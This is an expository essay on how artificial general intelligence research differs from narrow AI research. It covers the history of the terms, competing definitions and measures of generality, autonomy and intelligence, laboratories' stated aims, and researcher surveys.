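# Artificial general intelligence research and narrow AI research: differences in aims, methods and evaluation, and what they mean for governance

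## What the two terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for a machine that would match people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks nobody had prepared it for. Narrow AI refers to systems that do one task, or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess or translating text. IEEE's reference entry *Artificial general intelligence* treats AGI as a goal and contrasts it with narrow systems, which do well at their own task but cannot apply what they learned there to anything else. The terms therefore describe research programmes as much as machines. Some researchers build the best system they can for a chosen task, while others try to build one that can do most tasks, or learn to.

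Much of what the public now calls AI fits neither description neatly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write code, summarise court judgments and explain tax forms, and nobody built them for any one of those tasks. People disagree about whether any such system is AGI, and some prominent people in the industry claimed in September 2026 that one is. Laws already regulate systems of this kind, but much of the public argument is about AGI, and it is easy to confuse the two.

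### Some working vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the model does well on example data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and performs many distinct tasks; some US statutes call it a foundation model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or in use.

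A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness, and changing the harness can change the score substantially. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The benchmark places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, likens crediting the model with such gains to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and outsiders may be unable to separate them.

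### From intelligence in general to one task at a time

The founders of the field did not need the word "general" because they used "artificial intelligence" to mean general intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study for the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their plan listed seven topics, none of them an application, including language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creativity. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not a lack of machine capacity.

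Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, tried to build a program that could solve many kinds of problems. Their General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, kept its method of solving problems separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. A person gave the program a starting state, a goal, a list of permitted moves and a table showing which moves reduce which kinds of difference. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked up a move that would reduce it. If that move was not yet possible, the program set a new goal of reaching a state where it was, and started again. The same procedure worked on logic proofs and puzzles.

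The program had two weaknesses that explain much of what came next. Somebody had to restate every new problem in the program's terms, which often meant doing the difficult part by hand. The number of possible solutions also grew too fast to search. With ten possible moves at each step, a ten-step solution lies among ten billion sequences, and a twenty-step solution among a hundred billion billion. The table of differences narrowed the search in small puzzles, but much less in problems resembling those of ordinary life. The Dartmouth proposal had already noted that trying all possible answers is inefficient, and called for a theory of how large a calculation a problem demands. Predictions remained ambitious despite these weaknesses. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls Marvin Minsky forecasting in 1970 that machines would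 soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

Funding agencies lost patience in the early 1970s and pressed for useful applications. Researchers responded with expert systems, programs that apply a large set of if-then rules taken from specialists in one subject. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, used several hundred such rules. Researchers narrowed their subject partly because they had lost confidence, but doing so also helped with a technical problem, since detailed knowledge of one domain rules out most of the search that had defeated general methods. Narrow programs were also easier to evaluate, because a doctor could judge whether a recommended antibiotic was sensible, while nobody had an agreed way to judge whether a program was becoming more intelligent overall.

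By 1991, "AI" had come to mean only one part of the field. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had founded companies in speech and pattern recognition, complaining in a Computerworld interview that by AI people "usually just mean expert systems". He also complained that people stop counting an area as AI once engineers master it, and gave the example of machine vision, by then a $300 million business. The commercial boom in expert systems had already collapsed in the late 1980s. Through the 1990s, many researchers rebuilt the field's reputation by working on well-defined sub-problems such as speech recognition, where laboratories could compare their systems by measuring error rates on a shared set of recordings. Benchmarks of this kind reward specialisation, because a team can publish a small improvement in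 a speech recogniser's accuracy but has no comparable result to report for a program that does ten unrelated things poorly.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, typified the period. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess.

### How AGI got its name

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997 and comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He meant AI systems that at least equal the human brain in speed and complexity, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or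 a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

Burnell and colleagues reproduce this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like cognitive science than it was. Gubrud's measure was whether a system could replace people. He argued that people had always limited the pace of arms production and war because they tire, make mistakes and resist orders, and that a general substitute for the human brain would remove that limit. He thought it more realistic that AI systems would be only roughly human-like and would develop through unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence.

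The phrase did not spread from there. A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were using "Real AI" as the working title for a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he knew the title was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. He dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The difference matters little, but 2001 and 2007 are the better-supported dates.

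The book's definition differs from Gubrud's in a way that still causes trouble. Goertzel and Pennachin had in mind systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and able to learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Their test was whether a machine could learn what its makers had not put in, rather than whether it could take over a person's work, as in Gubrud's definition. A machine with an enormous library of ready-made skills could conceivably replace many workers without learning anything new, and so pass Gubrud's test but fail theirs. Their definition also included a degree of independence from human direction, which is separate from both the ability to learn and the ability to do a person's work.

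Goertzel acknowledged that the name had flaws. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and that "intelligence" has no settled meaning, though Legg and others have tried to define it formally. Goertzel liked the name's echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A community grew up around the term. The first AGI conference was held in Memphis in 2008 and became a regular series, and the AGI Society now has a journal.

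The history of the term "narrow AI" is less straightforward. In the 1991 interview, Kurzweil already spoke of systems that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". Goertzel credits him with using "narrow AI" as the opposite of "strong AI", Kurzweil's term for roughly what Goertzel called AGI. This use of "strong AI" is confusing because the term already had another meaning.

### Strong and weak AI are about minds

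The philosopher John Searle (1980) had made a different distinction two decades earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, which he did not dispute. He used "strong AI" for the view he set out to refute, that a computer with the right program literally is a mind, with understanding and other cognitive states, and that its program thereby explains human cognition.

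Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one such story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though the story leaves this out, because the programmers had supplied a representation of what people know about restaurants. Searle then imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would look exactly like a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese. Because he would be doing everything the computer does, Searle concluded that running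 a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's answer succeeds.

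The dispute over strong AI doesn't affect the contrast between narrow and general AI. Schank's program knew only about restaurants, yet its admirers credited it with real understanding, so people can claim strong AI for a very narrow system. A machine that could do every office job in the economy would be general even if Searle were right that it understood nothing. His argument takes no account of breadth; he thought it applied equally to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena. Gubrud made the separation explicit, writing that his systems "do not have to be 'conscious'", only usable. Goertzel avoided the term "strong AI" partly because Searle had already given it another meaning. He also thought its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

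### Bryson's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "AGI" caught on among researchers who were frustrated that their field had narrowed to projects like Deep Blue and wanted to return to its original goal. Some other researchers found the term insulting. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, was working in AI at the time and remembers it as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily separated researchers explicitly trying to build a machine that could do everything people do, whose work was considered meaningful, from everyone else, whose aims were considered limited and therefore frivolous. She adds that many supposedly narrow goals, including game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

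The two camps scorned each other. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". But Bryson has a strong case on the history, and today's language models are the best evidence for it. Their basic training task is to predict the next word of a text, which is as well defined as any task in the field, and engineers had long built word predictors as components of speech recognisers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that this task turned out to be special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. If he is right, the broadest systems anyone has built grew out of a narrow task, and researchers' stated ambitions in 2001 were a poor guide to whose work would matter.

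However, her objection to ranking researchers doesn't undermine the description of machines. Deep Blue could play only chess, regardless of how one ranks the people who built it.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and AGI

Three categories follow from this history. A narrow system, such as Deep Blue or Schank's restaurant program, was built and tested for one task or a small set of closely related tasks. How well it performs doesn't affect whether it is narrow. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

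A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, even if it does them badly. Musser notes that the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and several laws identify them by training compute. A company can also build a general-purpose model into a product with a single job, such as booking appointments, in which case the product is narrow even though the model is general.

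AGI, the contested term of the two, means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but authors disagree about which tasks, which people and how much independence the system must have. The leading laboratories also have their own definitions, so anything that depends on the term depends on whose definition is used. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an extract from a 2026 book, rejects the term AGI as too abused to be useful and instead describes a machine that could do a whole job end to end and stay in it indefinitely. It says today's frontier models are not yet such machines, though that is the goal, and compares them to a consultant whom a firm can hire only once.

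Some people treat general-purpose models as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That conclusion is reasonable if AGI requires only breadth, but those models plainly did not meet Gubrud's definition, because none of them could have run a factory. Calling something a general-purpose model does not require a position on whether it is AGI, so a regulator can apply the label to a product on sale today without first deciding what intelligence is.

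## Generality, performance and autonomy as three separate properties

Early definitions of AGI combined the ability to do a person's work, the ability to learn and a degree of independence. Systems are easier to compare when each of these is considered separately.

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance. Both definitions follow the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). Autonomy is how far a system acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as the capacity to act without external direction or control.

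A system's generality depends on the performance threshold used to assess it, so calling a system "general" is incomplete without stating the threshold. For example, a chatbot might match an unskilled adult on nearly every written task but a leading specialist on only a handful, which would make it general at the lower threshold and narrow at the higher one.

Even so, each property can vary without the others. Chess engines and the first language models show this for performance and generality. For autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale from A.0, where a system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. They put a Waymo driverless car at A.4, because it drives itself but may ask for human help in unusual situations, and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, because people have to start each task and check the results. The chatbot is more general, however, since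 it can translate, give advice and write code, while the car only drives. They rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as more autonomous than the chatbot but less general than both the chatbot and the car.

Autonomy also depends on decisions people make after training. Morris and colleagues describe a range of roles for an AI system, from a tool that a person fully controls to a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally a fully autonomous agent. A more capable system can fill more of these roles, but designers and users still choose among them, so someone could build an AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously.

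In practice the properties overlap somewhat. Morris and colleagues think that high autonomy may only work well in a system that knows when to ask a person for help, and they count that ability towards generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and write that more general agents can set their own objectives across domains, which makes autonomy part of generality. Their own ratings don't follow this, because they rate ChatGPT-3.5 fairly high on generality even though it sets no objectives. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) separate the two by listing five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent, including autonomy but not generality.

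### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Their examples date from 2023 and 2024.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
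| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

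In the paper's fifth version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), they renamed level 4 "Exceptional".

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. To earn a rating in the general column, a system must reach the threshold for that rating on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on a few.

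This is why language models appear in both columns. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading models Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. This made them "Emerging AGI" overall. Such systems perform very well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder, which researchers often call jaggedness. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a similar result from a group of 33 researchers, who used a standard theory of human abilities to compare AI with a well-educated adult. They found AI strong on tasks that draw on dense knowledge but critically weak in other areas, such as storing long-term memories.

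An uneven profile makes any single rating hard to interpret. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines two ways to reduce a profile to one number: the average score over a distribution of tasks, and the score a system reaches on all but a small share of them. Suppose system A scores 0.99 on 80% of tasks and 0.20 on the rest, while system B scores 0.75 on every task. A has the higher average, at 0.83, but if the score must be reached on at least 90% of tasks, A's is only 0.20 and B's is still 0.75. Which system ranks higher in the grid depends on what percentage of tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues decline to set one, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent.

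They also did not settle which tasks should count. Burnell and colleagues have since proposed a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to fill that gap. Majumdar argues that no choice of tasks is neutral, because generality exists only relative to a stated family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. "Human-level" specifies none of these, and people differ greatly in education and in the tools they have. This seems right to me as a point about wording, but anyone can still choose a sensible list of tasks and publish it.

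### Five degrees of breadth

The grid's other weakness is that it has only two columns. Siri, which sets alarms, answers questions and plays music, shares a column with a program that only plays chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a valuable starting point, but argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. Above a zero level, G.0, they propose five:

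- G.1, single speciality: one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related ones.
- G.2, task domain mastery: a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domain mastery: domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4, majority task domain mastery: most domains of human cognitive work.
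- G.5, fully general: every human cognitive task.

AlphaGo is at G.1, the Waymo car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The scale is an improvement for narrow systems because it separates a Go program from a car that must plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules. It is less useful for the systems that people now argue about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools is also at G.3, although it could do considerably more than ChatGPT-3.5, and the next level covers most human cognitive work. The labels also refer to "mastery", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 because it can complete tasks in several domains, which is a much lower standard. Someone who insisted on mastery might rate the same chatbot G.1 or G.0.

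### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid lists of human tasks altogether. They imagine an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but since anything can produce the reward, almost any game, puzzle or job fits the scheme. Their measure is:

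Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action, possibly with some randomness.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
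- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit of complexity.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The game lasts 100 rounds, and each correct guess earns a reward of 0.01. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head has a V of 0.5, the highest possible. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the same player's V is only 0.18. A player who keeps count will soon notice the bias and switch to guessing two, for a V of nearly 0.81. The agent does not know in advance which environment it faces, so a high Υ requires learning.

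Legg and Hutter give environments unequal weights because infinitely many environments can't all be weighted equally, and because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

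The measure gives specialised systems very low scores. A program that describes chess and a competent opponent is much longer than one that describes a coin game. If it is 1,000 bits longer, chess gets 2^1000 times less weight, and even perfect play barely changes the total score. Legg and Hutter would accept this result, because they point out that Kasparov would remain a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. But curing a disease is also complex, so the measure would give very little weight to that skill too. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) similarly criticises the very high weight given to the simplest problems. The exact measure also can't be used as a test, since no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes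 it as only a theoretical definition and looks for an approximation that researchers can run.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The universal measure does not account for preparation, so an agent whose builders have given it the answers scores as well as one that works them out. Chollet objects to this kind of scoring in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could probably have learned many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program because its builders supplied the intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

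He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If one leaves out the averaging over different courses of training, his formula has roughly this shape:

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ w(T) × GD(T) ÷ (P(T) + E(T)) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over the chosen scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration.
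- w(T) is the value that the assessor places on reaching the required skill at task T.
- GD(T) is generalisation difficulty, or how far the situations in the test depart from those the system trained on.
- P(T) is priors, the relevant knowledge the system had before training.
- E(T) is experience, the relevant information it received during training.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes intelligence as the speed at which a system acquires a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred matches and the other after ten million. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal, but by this definition the first is far more intelligent.

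Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation. A tic-tac-toe program that has checked every position does not generalise, because it can never encounter a new one. An image classifier that recognises cats in unfamiliar photographs generalises locally, within one well-sampled task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly. People show extreme generalisation, because they can take up entirely new kinds of task. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience. He also insists that a test situation should be new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise they can solve the problem themselves and build in the answer.

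Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, has a similar objection to current models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, and would learn better than people do while reading far less. But efficiency may not be all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Ordinary usage supports this doubt, because we don't call an experienced judge unintelligent for taking forty years to become good. For anyone worried about what a system might do next month, which skills it has may also matter more than how it acquired them.

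### Doing tasks, learning them, and who does the adapting

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose number includes Yann LeCun, use this difference to sort definitions of AGI. Some definitions ask whether a system can do tasks as delivered and others whether it can learn to do them. Definitions also differ in scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning, partly because speed of adaptation is something one can measure, whereas a test of doing needs an ever-growing list of tasks. (They also deny that anything is truly general, which is a separate argument.)

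The distinction is useful, but they apply it too neatly when they classify both the Levels of AGI and universal intelligence as definitions about performance. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system must do, and an agent cannot score well on the universal measure without learning. However, neither definition includes Chollet's deduction for data and built-in knowledge.

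In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes a different test of narrowness, based on whether the system or its engineers do the adapting. Kriuk counts hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a learning system, such as the size of its network or the speed at which it learns. Narrow systems need many. Automated systems tune them with another algorithm that has its own settings. Adaptive systems would need none, and general systems would also form their own goals. Today's large models cover a huge variety of tasks, but by this standard they are only "broader narrow intelligence" because people still adapt them through prompts and further training, and they cannot change their own structure to suit a problem.

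I don't think Kriuk's scheme works for sorting existing systems. Kriuk concedes that no system without hyperparameters exists, so nothing built so far qualifies as adaptive. Counting the choice of a prompt as engineering is also unconvincing, since a manager chooses words carefully when briefing a new employee, and nobody takes this as evidence that the employee is narrow. Requiring general systems to form their own goals again confuses generality with autonomy. But one can reject the scheme and still ask Kriuk's question of whether a company has to retrain or rebuild its system to make it do something new, or can just tell it what to do.

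### Seven hard cases

The table applies five of these definitions to systems that are hard to classify. Morris and colleagues placed the first five systems in their grid, and most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions. "Near the floor" means roughly what an agent would earn by following a fixed rule and ignoring its rewards.

| System | Levels of AGI | Breadth, after Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Who adapts it to a new task? |
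|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Narrow, level 0 | G.1 | Near the floor | None | Engineers |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Narrow, level 5 | G.1 | Near the floor | None once finished | Engineers |
| AlphaZero | Narrow, level 5 | G.2 as a learning method, G.1 as one trained player | Low, but above the chess engine | Low, because it needs millions of games | The system, within board games |
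| Protein-structure model (AlphaFold) | Narrow, level 5 | G.1 | Near the floor | Low; it generalises locally | Engineers |
| Chat model | General, level 1 in 2023 | G.3 | Unknown | Disputed | Users by prompting, engineers by training |
| Same model, locked to customer service | General as a model, narrow as a product | G.3 as a model, about G.2 as a product | Lower, if the lock holds | Unchanged for the model | Engineers |
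| Chat model that calls a chess engine | General, same level overall, level 5 at chess | G.3 | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Engineers, if they connected the engine |

A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, so on performance alone it belongs at level 5 of the narrow column. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because they don't count it as AI, even though one of their principles is to judge capabilities rather than processes.

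In AlphaZero's case, "system" can mean either the learning method or a trained network. DeepMind used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The method is therefore more general than any of the networks, since the one that plays chess cannot play Go. AlphaZero also learned from self-play without human games, which is impressive if the test is how much of the adapting a system does without people. It is much less impressive by Chollet's standard of how efficiently a system learns, because it needed millions of games to reach a skill that people approach after thousands.

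The definitions differ on whether restricting the customer-service assistant to questions about refunds makes it less general. Morris and colleagues say that an assessment should look at a model's potential, so the restriction does not change its generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that changes in deployment can alter a system's profile. Both positions are reasonable, because the first concerns the model and the second concerns the product. The product's rating also depends on how well the restriction holds. If a customer can persuade the assistant to write a computer program, the company is offering a general system, even if it did not intend to.

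A chat model connected to a chess engine plays superhuman chess, and a tester who sees only the moves has to credit the combination with that skill. On Chollet's definition, the connection adds nothing to the model's intelligence, because somebody else put in the knowledge that the engine contains. The case would be different if the model had noticed that it was bad at chess, found the engine and learned to use it without help. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar point in favour of language models when he tells Musser that they can call on other modules to cover their weaknesses, so that language opens the way to ever-broader abilities. The credit a model deserves therefore depends on who found the tool, which testers can't tell from the score alone.

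### Why a general-purpose model need not be AGI

A model can be general-purpose without doing anything well, but most definitions of AGI require more than generality. Morris and colleagues say that their Competent level, the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, best matches many existing definitions. The name of the level below, "Emerging AGI", is unfortunate because it makes a system sound like AGI, when Morris and colleagues themselves say that level falls short of what most people mean by the term. Chollet would require efficient learning on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that combines breadth, performance and autonomy.

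Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which of these conditions is used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on an ontology of capabilities, human psychometrics or skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise can't settle whether a model released in September 2026 is AGI. It does show that two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

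The level 1 ratings in the grid are also out of date. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current model might meet the Competent threshold on some reasonable list of tasks.

If AGI is defined by the ability to learn, it need not be a general-purpose model. A machine might start out knowing almost nothing but be able to master any profession from a few weeks of ordinary instruction. On its first day it would fail nearly every benchmark, and nobody could sell it as a general-purpose model. By Chollet's standard, it would already be more intelligent than any system that needed the whole internet to learn the same work.

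## What each kind of research aims at, and whether generality is the right aim

Researchers who build a narrow system can usually define success in advance. Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds early signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The hospital knows who will use the program, can measure how often its own doctors are wrong, and can decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed case. The project succeeds if the program performs better than the doctors, or as well as they do for less money.

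Researchers who aim at generality want competence at tasks nobody has named, so they can't write a specification for it. They have to choose a substitute, such as a sample of tasks or the abilities of a typical adult, and argue that success on it would carry over to everything else. This is why people who say they are building AGI can disagree about what would count as having built it.

### How laboratories state the general aim

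OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, under which a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis and Nilsson in their 2026 paper on specialisation.

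The same program can meet one of these aims and fail another. A program that did all office work as well as a typical employee but couldn't repair a pipe would probably satisfy Hassabis's definition. It would fail Nilsson's test, because people pay plumbers, and it would fail the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people. If the program became better than every office worker, whether it met the charter's definition would depend on whether office work makes up most of the valuable work in the economy. If it also needed a manager to approve each step, it would not be highly autonomous, as the charter requires, though neither Hassabis nor Nilsson mentions autonomy in these statements. The charter's wording also gives little weight to what people do for free.

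OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out work and autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI as the company's mission and adds the goal of giving "truly general AI" to as many people as possible, but defines neither term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares this statement with the 2018 charter and finds that it puts less emphasis on AGI. Musser reports that a little over four months later the company said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model.

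The definition of AGI has practical consequences for OpenAI because its charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and estimating that chance requires knowing which systems would count as AGI.

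Definitions have also moved towards what computers are good at. One older proposal was the coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. There may be good reasons to study this smaller set of tasks, but a laboratory whose system masters them has not reached the original goal.

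### Who pursues AGI, and what researchers say they want

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 45 AGI research projects in 2017. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the count in 2020 and found 72. These counts are useful as history, but they treat a small academic project and a company with thousands of employees as one project each. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the leading companies whose stated goal is to build AGI. Science News reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek has the same aim (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*). The aim has thus spread from a small community that other researchers mocked to several of the companies that build frontier models.

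Researchers as a whole are less committed to AGI as a goal. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on computer processing of human language, found that 58% thought AGI should be an important concern for their field and 57% thought recent research had brought AGI significantly closer. But 23% expected AI to bring revolutionary change while denying that AGI should be an important concern.

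The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a broader survey for its report on the future of the field and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Asked to choose between priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly.

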